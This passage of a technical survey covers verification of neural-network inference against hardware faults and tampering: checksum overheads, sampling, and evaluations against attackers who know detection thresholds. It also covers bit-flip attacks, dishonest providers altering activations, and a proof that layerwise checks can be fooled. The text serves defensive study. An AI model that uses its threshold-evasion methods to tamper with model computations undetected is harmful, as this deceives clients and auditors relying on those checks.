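The problem is worse in attention. A 4,096-token prompt gives a matrix of 16.8 million attention scores, and each layer has many of these matrices. Checking each step separately means storing them all. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the checks into a single attention kernel, which ran 3.69 to 7.56 times as fast as separately checked steps. The checks added an average of 13.9% to attention time. In simulations of whole models, the overhead was 4.7% for detecting errors and 9.1% for correcting them.

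This kernel also checks the attention scores, which the single sum used by Titopoulos and colleagues does not cover. However, it checks two steps inside softmax, finding the largest score and adding up the exponentials, only by whether the results fall within plausible limits, so small errors there can go undetected.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. For a multiplication of an M × K matrix of activations by a K × N matrix of weights, *BitPrefill* (2026) gives the formula

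I = 2MNK / (bₐMK + b_wNK + bₒMN)

where bₐ, b_w and bₒ are the bytes per activation, weight and output. The formula assumes that the GPU moves each matrix only once.

Dividing a GPU's peak operations per second by its peak bytes per second gives a ratio to compare with a multiplication's arithmetic intensity. For the T4 this ratio is 203. Arithmetic limits the speed of a multiplication with a higher intensity, while memory limits one with a lower intensity and leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. A check can use that idle time and add almost no running time, provided it doesn't move more data.

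Newer hardware has made such idle time more common. The T4 does 5.9 times as many float16 operations per second as its predecessor, the P4, but has only 1.7 times the memory bandwidth.

### A different check for each layer

Intensity varies widely even within one network. Kosaian and Rashmi calculated values from 1 to 511 for the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on high-definition images. They therefore chose one of two checks for each layer.

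The global check compares one sum for the entire output with a prediction from the summed inputs. It needs the least arithmetic, but a separate kernel has to combine partial sums from across the GPU. In the thread-level check, each thread, the smallest unit of work on a GPU, checks the small tile of the output that it computes. It uses numbers it has already loaded, so the check adds no memory traffic. Many threads compute the same sums, but in a layer limited by memory this extra arithmetic takes little additional time.

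Of the three versions of the check, the one that sums only the weights was almost always the fastest, although it does not use the fewest tensor-core operations. Suppose a thread computes an 8 × 8 tile, which takes 32 tensor-core operations at each step. Repeating the calculation adds 32 more. Summing both inputs first adds only one, but the sums run on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which are already busy with tasks such as calculating memory addresses. Summing only the weights adds four tensor-core operations but needs fewer ordinary additions than summing both inputs.

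Before deployment, the software times both checks on each layer and keeps the faster one. Kosaian and Rashmi tested this on 14 image and recommendation networks in float16. Compared with using the global check everywhere, it reduced the overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3. The overhead fell from 17% to 4.6% for a small video-analysis network, and from 5.3% to 3.5% for Wide-ResNet-50, a large image classifier. Repeating the calculation within each thread added more than 70% overhead for matrices of size 1,024 and above.

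The choice also affects which faults the detector can catch. The global check can use weight sums stored before deployment, so it can detect weights that have since changed in memory. The thread-level check sums the weights as it loads them, so it misses such changes. But its sums cover fewer entries and contain less rounding noise, which should allow a lower threshold. Kosaian and Rashmi compared running times rather than detection rates, so the size of this benefit is unclear.

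### Long prompts and single tokens

In a language model, the number of rows M in a weight multiplication is the number of tokens the model processes at once. M can be in the thousands during prefill, but it is 1 when the model generates text for a single user. The table applies the formula to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix with two bytes per number and shows how much arithmetic three versions of the checksum add.

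| Rows | Operations per byte | Extra arithmetic, summing the weights each time | Extra arithmetic, with stored weight sums | Extra arithmetic, summing the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.04% | 100% |
| 64 | 62 | 0.8% | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 228 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 4,096 | 1,365 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

Summing the activations gains nothing when there is only one row, because the sum is the row itself and multiplying it by the weights repeats the original multiplication. Stored weight sums avoid this problem and add only one number to read for every 4,096 weights.

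Measurements on real models show the same contrast between the two phases. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that arithmetic limits speed once a prompt exceeds about 1,000 tokens. On an A100 GPU, four Qwen3 models used more than 70% of peak arithmetic speed for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. For single-token generation, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an arithmetic intensity of one to two operations per byte.

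Serving many users together raises the intensity, though often by less than the table suggests. In one example from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a model generating text for 64 requests at once performs about 11 operations per byte on an H20 GPU, whose ratio is 74. When memory traffic reaches 80% of its peak, arithmetic is at only 12% of its peak. The intensity of 11 is well below the table's 62, probably in part because each request has to read its own key-value cache.

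During generation, then, a detector can do extra arithmetic without adding much time, but it should avoid reading the weights again, which would nearly double the time for a multiplication. It also has to avoid launching extra kernels. On a T4, reading the weights in this example takes about 100 microseconds, so a kernel that takes 5 microseconds to start adds 5%. On a GPU with ten times the bandwidth, the same start time would add nearly 50%.

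A check takes some time even when it is built into the multiplication kernel. Altenbernd and colleagues measured an overhead of 6% to 13% for such checksums on L40S GPUs, excluding the time to calculate thresholds. The overhead was much smaller with 64 requests at once, and close to that of the Cauchy–Schwarz check.

### Measured costs, from 2020 to 2026

Two studies from 2020 are still common reference points, although both tested image classifiers on hardware that is now old. Hari and colleagues put the overhead of checking 8-bit convolutions at 6% to 23% on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, even though the check added less than 1% to the number of operations. They could not build the check into NVIDIA's closed convolution software, so they estimated the overhead of doing so by timing the extra work separately and adding it to the normal running time.

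They also found that a small addition to a layer can slow it considerably. One version of the check stores its sums as extra filters, and adding eight filters to a layer could double its running time, probably because the GPU works in fixed-size tiles and needed another one. The larger convolutions added 42% to the running time of VGG16, but only 2% and 10% to that of two versions of the network from which other researchers had removed less useful filters.

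Zhao and colleagues measured an overhead of 4% to 8% for their system, FT-Caffe, running four networks on Intel Xeon processors with 64 images at a time. FT-Caffe runs a simple detection check after every convolution and computes the extra sums needed for correction only if the check finds an error.

More recent work builds checks into the chip. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) targets an accelerator for uses such as cars and industrial machines. The accelerator uses block floating point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent and each number keeps its own mantissa. Rounding caused a conventional checksum on the final outputs to raise many false alarms.

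Their design checks each part of the calculation separately. The mantissas are integers, so an exact checksum works for them. The exponent circuit finishes early and uses the spare time to compute the exponents again, pairing the numbers with different adders so that a permanent defect is less likely to repeat its error. The circuits that convert between formats take up only 0.2% of the chip, so the design duplicates them.

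Zhang and colleagues compared their design with two alternatives on the same chip area. Full duplication increased running time by 20% to 132%. Repeating only the most sensitive layers, which for language models meant the first and last 20%, increased it by 10% to 70%. Their design increased it by 3.55% on average and detected more than 98% of errors from random faults, with a delay of less than a microsecond.

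The comparison probably exaggerates the difference a little. The 3.55% is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to large values than an ordinary average does. For example, overheads of 1% and 16% have a geometric mean of 4% but an ordinary average of 8.5%. The equal-area rule also puts duplication at a disadvantage, because two copies must fit into the space of one. Duplication still protected the models best at high fault rates.

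The extra hardware depends on the size of the array of multipliers. The ranges below cover two ways of moving data through it.

| Array | Extra chip area | Extra power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 9.40–17.00% | 22.36–23.48% |
| 64 × 64 | 2.53–3.82% | 4.80–6.33% |
| 128 × 128 | 1.30–1.80% | 2.81–3.05% |

The overhead shrinks as the array grows because the checking circuits sit mostly along its edges. Doubling the array's width and height doubles the length of its edges but quadruples the number of multipliers.

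Other designs have similar overheads. The attention check by Titopoulos and colleagues adds 5.3% to area and less than 1.9% to energy, and the circuit that Xie and colleagues use to count errors adds 1.42% to area and 1.79% to power. These figures don't measure the overhead of running the same checks in software on an existing GPU.

Responding to alarms also takes time. In their study of training, Altenbernd and colleagues point out that monitoring adds a fixed overhead to each step, while the time spent recomputing grows with the number of faults. If monitoring adds 1% and the system repeats one step in 1,000, the total overhead is 1.1%. If a defective GPU makes it repeat every tenth step, the total is 11%, and replacing the GPU is better. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each percentage point of overhead is equivalent to losing about 100 of them.

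### Checking only some layers

Huang and colleagues used their results on how errors spread to choose which multiplications to check. They put checksums only on those that keep the data the same width or make it narrower, such as the attention output projection and the down projection. These account for 31% to 32% of the matrix work in the three language models they tested, and checking them prevented 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy loss that faults caused.

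The saving is smaller than it looks if the goal is to find faults. More than two-thirds of the matrix work is unchecked, so if random faults occur in proportion to the work, the detector will miss the same share of them. It should still find most persistent defects eventually, because the same circuits also run the checked multiplications. The 31% is a share of operations, and the share of running time could be quite different.

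Another of their methods protects only the first token of an answer. After prefill, the model generates that token twice from the same key-value cache, and the system starts again if the two differ. This increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Among faults injected during prefill or the first token, it caught 82.20% of those that lowered accuracy. It mostly missed faults that had corrupted the cache, since both attempts read the same wrong values. The method requires the model to always pick the most likely token, because random choices could make the two attempts differ without a fault.

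Huang and colleagues also tried making errors less harmful by running the down projection in 8-bit integers. On the ARC science questions, this raised Phi's accuracy with faults from 81.76% to 83.01%, but lowered its accuracy without faults from 85.20% to 84.39%. By those figures, the change improves average accuracy only if faults affect more than about 39% of answers, so it makes little sense on ordinary hardware.

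### Checking a random sample

A detector can instead check every layer, but only in a random sample of passes through the model. This reduces the average overhead in proportion to the fraction of passes checked. The software needs a version of each kernel without the check, which it runs in the remaining passes.

Suppose the detector checks 10% of passes, a persistent fault spoils every pass and the check always detects it. The chance that the detector has checked at least one of the first 29 passes is

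1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.953

so it will find the fault within 29 passes with about 95% probability. At 50 passes per second, that takes about 0.6 seconds. A transient fault that spoils a single pass has only a 10% chance of detection, however long the detector runs.

| Share of passes checked | Passes needed to find a persistent fault with at least 95% probability | Chance of catching a single transient fault |
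|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1% |
| 10% | 29 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

Most real defects cause errors only occasionally, and most checks miss some of those errors. Suppose a defect spoils one pass in 100 and the check catches 76% of the spoiled passes it examines. If the check runs on 10% of passes, the chance of an alarm on any given pass is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.76 = 0.00076. It then takes about 3,900 passes, or 79 seconds, to reach a 95% chance of at least one alarm. If the defect spoils one pass in a million, it takes about nine days.

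In both cases, about 39 spoiled passes occur in that time. The sampling rate therefore limits how many wrong results a defect is likely to produce before an alarm, even when its error rate is unknown. But if every error is below the detection threshold, checking more passes will not catch the defect.

### Checking later

A detector can also save time by delaying the comparison. In the global check that Kosaian and Rashmi describe, the GPU adds up a layer's outputs while they are still on the chip, but makes the final comparison while the next layer is running.

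A designer could go further and compare all the sums at the end of a pass. The language model in the earlier example does 224 weight multiplications per pass and runs 50 passes per second. Starting a 5-microsecond kernel after each multiplication would add about 1.1 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond pass, or 5.6%, while a single kernel at the end would add 0.03%. When the model generates text for one user, the detector has to keep only two sums per multiplication, which would take less than two kilobytes in total if each sum takes four bytes.

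The disadvantage is that the model keeps computing with a wrong result until the comparison. The software has to hold back the token until then, and after an alarm it also has to remove the new entries from the key-value cache. A delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters in a chat service but may matter in a vehicle, where, as Zhang and colleagues note, a system often has only milliseconds to detect a fault before it becomes dangerous.

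### Comparing the techniques

Most of the figures in this table come from different hardware and workloads, so small differences between them mean little. Only the three rows from Zhang and colleagues come from the same experiment. A dagger (†) marks an overhead that is an estimate, an operation count, a share of chip area or power, or a time for only part of the work. A double dagger (‡) marks an entry that does not give a measured share of faults or harmful outcomes that were detected. Marked entries cannot be compared directly with unmarked ones.

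| Technique | Cost | Coverage | Fault model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication (Zhang and colleagues) | 20–132% | Best protection of the three designs‡ | Random transient and permanent faults |
| Repeating sensitive layers (Zhang and colleagues) | 10–70% | Moderate, weaker at high fault rates‡ | Random transient and permanent faults |
| Exact checksum and repeated exponents (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.55% | Over 98% | Random transient and permanent faults |
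| Convolution checksum (Hari and colleagues) | 6–23%† | All output corruption seen in beam tests | Particle beam |
| FT-Caffe (Zhao and colleagues) | 4–8% | Corrects errors as well as detecting them‡ | Up to 100 wrong values in one row or column |
| Check chosen for each layer (Kosaian and Rashmi) | 3.5% and 4.6% in two examples† | Timing comparison only‡ | One wrong output per multiplication |
| Merged attention check (Dai and colleagues) | 13.9% of attention time† | Covers all steps of attention‡ | Transient errors |
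| Checksum on linear layers (Altenbernd and colleagues) | 6–13% | Misses some flips that change the text‡ | 1 to 256 flipped outputs |
| Calibrated bfloat16 checksum (Khosla) | Under 0.1%† | 76% of exponent flips, none in the lowest mantissa bits | One flipped output bit |
| Checksums on selected layers (Huang and colleagues) | About 31% of the work of a full check† | 80–90% of accuracy loss prevented‡ | One flipped bit |
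| First token generated twice (Huang and colleagues) | 3.37% longer to first token† | 82.20% of harmful faults | Computation faults up to the first token |
| Attention checksum circuit (Titopoulos and colleagues) | 5.3% area, under 1.9% energy† | About 99.5%, without false positives | One random register flip |
| Error-counting circuit (Xie and colleagues) | 1.42% area, 1.79% power† | Ignores small errors by design‡ | Random transient flips |
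| Small checker network (DeepDyve) | 3–37% | 76–95% of misclassifications | Random weight flips |
| 200-token test prompt (LM-Fix) | 1–8% | 91–99.8% | One random weight flip |
| Error-correcting memory | Up to 10% | Repairs single flips, can miss triple flips‡ | Flips in stored data |

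## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows the threshold

Most published coverage figures come from random faults. DeepDyve and LM-Fix also faced deliberate attacks, but those attacks took no account of the detector. An attacker who knows the threshold will look for the most harmful change that stays below it. In general form, the attacker chooses a set of changes δ to the numbers in the computation so as to

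maximise harm(δ), subject to rᵢ(δ) ≤ τᵢ for every check i

where rᵢ is the residual of check i and τᵢ is its threshold. Harm can mean lost accuracy, or how far the score of a wrong answer rises above that of the right one. A tester has to solve the same problem, or come close, to find out how much protection a detector gives. A failed attack proves little, because a better search might have succeeded.

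### What a threshold rules out

A threshold rules out the easiest attack, a single huge error such as a flip in the highest exponent bit. The attacker then has to introduce errors in many places, each too small to matter on its own, and choose the direction of each one.

Errors of the same size can do far more damage if an attacker chooses their directions than if the directions are random. Suppose an attacker can change each of 4,096 activations by 0.01, and each change moves the score of a wrong answer up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. If the attacker chooses every direction so the effects add up, the score moves by 0.01 × 4,096, or about 41, which is 64 times as far. A detector can therefore pass a test with random errors just below the threshold and still offer little protection against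 an attacker.

To choose the directions, the attacker needs to know how each number affects the output. These effects depend on the weights and the input and take time to compute, and knowing them helps only an attacker who can control the faults precisely.

A threshold on a sum restricts an attacker less than a threshold on each number, because large errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. Comparing each number with a recomputed value prevents this cancellation.

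### Who can meet these requirements

The table compares an outsider who flips bits in memory with a dishonest provider, a company that runs a model for a client on its own hardware and alters the results.

| Requirement | Remote memory attacker | Dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Only if they are public or have leaked | Yes |
| The user's input | Usually not | Yes |
| Time to compute the changes | Days or weeks, for changes to stored weights | Until the user expects an answer |
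| Control of each change | Single bits, in memory cells that happen to flip | Any value |
| Number of places | Few, because each flip takes effort | Any number |

A memory attacker can prepare a few changes to stored weights in advance, but these have to do harm whatever inputs arrive later. Spreading thousands of tiny changes over the activations of one request is realistic only for the provider, unless a memory attack gives an outsider full access to GPU memory, as GPUBreach did. An organisation that checks its own cluster should worry mainly about memory attackers, and a client who buys answers from someone else should worry mainly about the provider.

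### Several faults in one attack

If a detector catches each fault independently with probability p, the chance that n faults all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Khosla's checksum caught 76% of single exponent flips, so one flip escapes 24% of the time. Three flips in separate multiplications all escape with probability

0.24³ ≈ 0.014

or 1.4% of the time, and ten escape less than once in a million attempts. If a threshold forces an attacker to use more faults, and the detector has a fair chance of catching each one, the attack becomes much more likely to raise an alarm.

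The same checksum, however, caught none of the flips in the lowest mantissa bits. With p = 0, the formula gives a chance of escape of 1 for any n, so an attacker can inject any number of these flips as long as their combined error in each row stays below the threshold.

The 1.4% figure also assumes that the attacker picks flips without regard to whether the check will catch them. The checksum missed sign flips mainly when the affected number was small. An attacker who can see the numbers may be able to pick only flips that the check will miss, in which case the 76% no longer applies. A defender can rely on independence only if it comes from the defender's own random choices.

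### RADAR and the most significant bits

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, reported an early test against an attacker who knew their defence, a check for image classifiers with 8-bit weights. They first ran an existing attack, which searches for the most damaging bits, 100 times with ten flips each. All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20, a small classifier, hit the most significant bit of a weight, as did 913 on the larger ResNet-18. Most of the affected weights were between −32 and 32, and flipping this bit changes a weight by 128, so the attack turned small weights into very large ones.

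RADAR divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and stores two bits of the sum, the ones worth 128 and 256. Flipping the most significant bit of one weight in a group always changes the 128 bit. Flipping the most significant bits of two weights in the same direction changes the sum by 256, which changes the 256 bit, but flipping them in opposite directions leaves the sum and both stored bits unchanged.

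RADAR makes cancellation harder by using a secret key to determine which weights it adds and which it subtracts. Suppose a group contains the weights 5 and −3. Flipping their most significant bits turns them into −123 and 125, and the plain sum is 2 both before and after. If the key makes RADAR subtract the second weight, the result changes from 5 − (−3) = 8 to −123 − 125 = −248, a difference of 256 that RADAR can detect from its stored bits. A random key gives the two weights the same sign half the time, and the flips then go undetected. RADAR therefore also interleaves the groups, so that each contains weights far apart in the layer, at a spacing the attacker does not know. Two flips meant to cancel will then usually be in different groups, where each causes an alarm.

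Against the original attack, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips on ResNet-18. When a group of weights triggers an alarm, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. With groups of 512 weights, zeroing raised accuracy from 0.18% after the attack to 60.69%, compared with 69.79% without faults. In a simulation of an Arm processor, the interleaved check added 1.83% to the running time, while a standard error-detecting code (CRC) added about 10%.

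Li, Rakin and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew how the check worked but not the key or the spacing. In one test, the attacker paired each of the ten harmful flips with another in the opposite direction. Detection fell sharply without interleaving but barely changed with it. In another test, the attacker flipped the second most significant bits instead of the most significant ones. On ResNet-20, the attacker then needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten had done before. RADAR can also cover those bits by storing three bits per group instead of two, which increases its storage by half.

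Forcing an attacker to make 30 flips instead of 10 helps more if flips are hard to produce. Li, Rakin and colleagues assumed that each flip takes time and effort, but GPUThor has since produced about one per second on an A5000 with error correction off. The number of flips now probably matters less than their position, because the attacker needs useful bits that are stored in vulnerable memory cells. Finding 30 such bits is still considerably harder than finding 10. If RADAR protects the top two bits, the attacker could also target the next bit down, which the study did not test.

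*Aegis* (2023), unrelated to ByteDance's system of the same name, increases the number of flips an attacker needs in another way. It gives a network several exits, where a small classifier can produce the answer early, and distributes inputs among them at random, so the attacker has to corrupt all the exits. An earlier multi-exit design without this randomness failed against an attack adapted to it. Under a second adapted attack, that design was more vulnerable than the unprotected network, so a defence tested only against existing attacks can make a network less secure.

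### TAO and calibrated thresholds

A dishonest provider can make far smaller changes to activations than a bit-flip attack can control. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes can alter a model's answer without exceeding the detector's thresholds. In their system, the provider publishes hashes of the model's weights in advance, so it cannot change the weights unnoticed. Someone else can then rerun the model and compare the results. If the results differ too much, the two sides repeatedly split the model until they reach a single operation on which they disagree. This takes 13 rounds for Qwen3-8B if each round halves the remaining part.

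Yao and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. They ran 50 inputs through each model and recorded how much the results of every operation differed between each pair of GPUs. They then set a separate threshold for each percentile of the differences, using three times the largest value seen at that percentile to leave a safety margin.

Setting error thresholds at several percentiles prevents an attacker from giving every number the largest error that occurs in an honest computation. Suppose the thresholds for an operation are 0.000003 at the median and 0.0003 at the maximum. The attacker can change a few numbers by 0.0003, but at least half of them have to stay within 0.000003 of the recomputed values.

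Yao and colleagues compared these thresholds with two theoretical bounds. The deterministic bound covers the worst case, like the classical rule for checksums, and grows with the number of additions, k. The probabilistic bound assumes independent rounding errors, grows with 4√k and holds with at least 99.93% probability. For 4,096 additions, these factors are 4,096 and 256. On the two language models they tested, typical measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. On ResNet-152, an image classifier, the errors and bounds were similar in size.

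The simulated attacker knew the model, the input and all the thresholds, and could alter the result of any operation. An automated search looked for changes that would make the model output a particular wrong word or class. Each input had five of these targets, with scores ranging from relatively close to the right answer's score to far below it. The table shows the success rates, with ranges covering the five groups of targets.

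| Model | Calibrated thresholds | Probabilistic bound | Deterministic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The attack also failed every time when Yao and colleagues loosened the calibrated thresholds by a factor of three. They made 1,250 attempts per setting, so the true success rate of this search could still be up to about 0.24%. The result is strong evidence for calibrating thresholds instead of deriving them from theory, at least for language models. Calibration also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

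On Qwen3-8B, the failed attacks closed about 4% of the gap between the right answer and the target, and about 10% with the looser thresholds. Even in the easiest group, the target started roughly 18 points behind on the model's raw score scale, which makes it tens of millions of times less likely than the right answer. The attacks moved the scores by about 0.8 points on average. That is far too little to close a gap of 18, but it is probably enough when the model's first choice is less than about twice as likely as its second, which happens often in ordinary text. A provider could then influence many of these close choices over a long answer, even if it could never force a particular unlikely word.

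Yao and colleagues suggest handling near-ties between tokens with a rule fixed in advance, such as choosing among the tokens with a random seed derived from public data. The provider would then gain little from moving one token slightly ahead. They did not test this rule under attack, and it would still need a cutoff for what counts as a near-tie, which an attacker might exploit.

All these tests used 32-bit arithmetic. The software settings that make the GPU's results more repeatable increased Qwen3-8B's response time by 0.3%, not counting the second run of the model. Settling a dispute takes 0.46 to 1.00 times the computation of another pass. A client can reduce the extra computation by checking only a random sample of answers. If 5% get a second run and the comparison misses one fraud in 1,000, each fraudulent answer has a 4.995% chance of being detected.

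### Less margin in bfloat16

Untampered results vary much more in bfloat16 than in 32-bit arithmetic, so a detector has to tolerate larger differences. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that an attack can stay within this tolerance.

The AFTUNE system lets a client audit a provider that trains or runs a model. The provider records the activations between blocks of layers and sends hashes of them to the client. Later, a protected area of the provider's processor recomputes the blocks the client selects and checks whether the results match the provider's records within a tolerance.

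Jin and colleagues searched for small changes to the recorded activations that would alter the model's answer, and compared their size with the errors from honest recomputation. In bfloat16, the harmful changes were often within or close to the range of these errors, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also raise many false alarms. In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors from honest recomputation were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest harmful change. Jin and colleagues therefore regard 32-bit as the minimum precision for checking a model's answers.

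The smallest harmful changes were mostly in the later layers, where a change passes through fewer steps before the output. Larger blocks gave the attacker fewer recorded activations to alter, but they also increased the honest error because rounding accumulated over more layers. Enlarging the blocks is therefore not a simple way to restore the margin.

Changes to the weights during training were easier to distinguish from rounding error. Planting a hidden trigger or a specific wrong answer required changes orders of magnitude larger than the errors from honest recomputation, even in bfloat16.

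Jin and colleagues argue that the bfloat16 weakness would be hard to exploit in a live service, because the provider would have to compute a suitable change for each request before the user expected an answer. They call this "a practical mitigation rather than a security guarantee", which seems right, because a provider has plenty of time when the client submits a large batch of work to finish overnight, or when the provider can predict the prompt.

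AFTUNE's result is consistent with TAO's, since both found a useful margin in 32-bit arithmetic, but it means that TAO's 0% attack success rate may not hold for a model served in bfloat16. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models split across several machines and found that chosen deviations no larger than ordinary hardware differences disabled the models, while random deviations of that size did not.

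### Small errors that grow from layer to layer

TAO and AFTUNE both check a model in pieces. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that every piece can pass its check while the final output is completely wrong.

The proof starts with any network of a common type and adds extra numbers to each layer. These are always zero in a correct run, so the new network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Each middle layer multiplies the extra numbers by a fixed factor, and the last layer adds them to the output. If the first layer outputs a tiny value instead of zero, the error is within the tolerance. The later layers compute correctly from the value they receive, so they also pass their checks, even though the error keeps growing.

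In Zamir's example, the network has 20 layers, the tolerance is 0.001 and each middle layer doubles the extra numbers. After 18 doublings, an error of 0.001 has grown to about 262. The last layer multiplies it by 0.15, so the output changes by about 40, enough to move a score across its normal range of −20 to 20. Since 0.15 is an ordinary size for a weight, no individual weight would look suspicious.

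The result applies to a purpose-built network and does not show that ordinary models amplify errors this much. Zamir argues that a client should not rule out such a network when the provider supplies the model, because it would perform normally in any test of its outputs. An organisation that trained its own model has less reason to worry. Yao and colleagues found that the differences between GPUs did not grow systematically with depth in their three models, although no attacker had chosen those differences.

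A defender can estimate the danger by measuring how strongly each layer's errors affect the output. If a change of size 1 in the result of layer i moves the final score by at most Gᵢ, then errors within the tolerances τᵢ move it by at most

G₁τ₁ + G₂τ₂ + … + Gₙτₙ

With 32 layers, a tolerance of 0.001 and Gᵢ = 10 everywhere, the sum is 0.32. In Zamir's network, G for the first layer is about 40,000. The sum is a guarantee only if each Gᵢ holds for every possible input, which is hard to prove for a large model. Values measured on sample inputs give an estimate at best. Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample* that TAO has no theorem limiting how local errors combine.

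The problem disappears when the tolerance is zero. Each layer then has only one acceptable result for a given input, so if every layer passes, the final output must be correct.

### Secret random choices

A detector can give each number in a row a random plus or minus sign before adding them up, so an attacker can't plan errors that are sure to cancel. Two equal and opposite errors still cancel half the time. With ten independent sets of signs, they go undetected about once in 1,000 attempts, but the detector has to compute ten checksums instead of one. For small matrices, reading the data can take longer than repeating the multiplication in protected hardware, so *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* treats its random check as optional and leaves it off in all the configurations it evaluates.

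Lim and Yong measured how easily a dishonest provider can escape detection if it sees which results it must prove before its submission is final. In their system, the provider commits to all the intermediate results and then proves that a random sample of them is correct. If the software derives the sample from the provider's submission, the provider can see which results were chosen and submit a different version if the choice is unfavourable. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With a sample large enough to catch a particular fraud 65% of the time, the provider needed an average of three attempts to escape. The client therefore has to accept one final submission before the sample is drawn, and the draw has to use randomness that the provider cannot predict or influence.

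When each audit uses a new sample, the formula for repeated faults applies even to an attacker who knows the system. In Lim and Yong's test on Llama-2-70B, each audit checked three of 161 parts chosen at random, plus the first and last parts. Each audit has a 1.9% chance of detecting one wrong part among the 161. If the same fault recurs in every answer, the chance of detecting it reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. A fault that occurs in only one answer can be audited at most once.

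Secret randomness does not help detect errors that are smaller than the tolerance in every weighted sum. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* states this limit and counts such errors as rounding noise. Keeping the threshold secret adds little protection, because anyone with the same type of GPU can measure how much results vary without tampering.

### Looking for too many near misses

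An attacker who uses the full tolerance in many places produces unusually many residuals just below the threshold. In Khosla's tests, only 1% of fault-free rows, or about 40 in each multiplication, had residuals above 44% of the threshold. If the rows are independent, 80 or more rows would exceed that level by chance less than once in ten million multiplications.

A second alarm that goes off at 80 rows would therefore add very few false positives, and counting rows takes almost no computation. An attacker could then make larger errors in only a few dozen rows, and the room for undetected error in every other row would shrink by more than half. TAO's percentile thresholds apply a similar idea to the individual numbers in a result.

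*IMMACULATE* (2026) collects this kind of evidence over many requests. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary use, and the provider has to prove how far its answers deviate from those of the model it claims to run. The deviations in a single answer may look like rounding, but a systematic change becomes distinguishable as requests accumulate. The method is suited to catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but an attacker who alters a few selected answers leaves much less evidence.

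### Reproducible computation and higher precision

If two honest runs always give identical results, a detector that repeats the computation can set its tolerance to zero, which leaves an attacker no room for small changes. Reproducible software may add very little overhead, judging by the figures of 0.3% for TAO and less than 0.01% at ByteDance. The larger drawback is reduced flexibility, since both runs generally need the same type of GPU, the same software version and the same way of grouping requests. According to Yao and colleagues, making results identical across different hardware means giving up the manufacturers' optimised software and redesigning many parallel operations.

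Reproducibility also needs testing on each system. Khosla ran 44 cases repeatedly on a single T4 GPU and got identical results in every case, but warns against assuming the same for other hardware. Lim and Yong repeated 20 runs of a fixed model on fixed inputs, and four of them produced different tokens. Some operations have no reproducible version on some chips, so AFTUNE has to store extra data for the layers that contain them.

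Reproducible software does not remove the tolerance from a checksum check, because the two sides still round at different points.

Running the check in higher precision helps less. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a check that runs in 32-bit precision and sets its tolerance at three times the rounding error measured on each device. In one example, a corrupted product had a residual of 0.00201, above the tolerance of 0.000606. The extra precision removes nearly all the check's own rounding error, but not the error already present in a bfloat16 result. To reduce that error, the designer has to check the result before the chip rounds it or run the model in higher precision. Storing weights in 32 bits doubles the memory they need, and roughly doubles the time to generate each token when reading the weights limits the speed.

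### Exact checks on stored data

RADAR's two-bit sums forced a memory attacker to target the next less significant bit, but an exact check such as a full hash covers every bit of every weight, so it detects even small changes. The attacker then has to act between two scans or interfere with the checker.

Hashing the weights prevents a dishonest provider from replacing the model unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the provider from altering the activations. TAO and AFTUNE both rely on these hashes, so their simulated attackers could alter only the results of a computation. AFTUNE also hashes the activations at block boundaries, so the provider cannot change its records after learning which blocks the client will check. When training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, recording and hashing this data added 11% to 28% to the running time, with larger blocks adding less. The records for 2,048 training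 examples took up between 179 and 304 gigabytes.

An operator can combine an inexpensive threshold check on every operation with exact recomputation of a random sample. The threshold forces the attacker to spread the damage over many operations, and this makes a random sample more likely to include one of them. If an attack has to alter 30 operations and the client recomputes a random 10% of them exactly, the chance of detection is

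1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Without the threshold, the attacker could do the same damage by altering one operation, and recomputing the sample would detect the change only 10% of the time. Recomputing the sample adds about 10% to the total computation and requires reproducible software and stored inputs for any operation the client might select.
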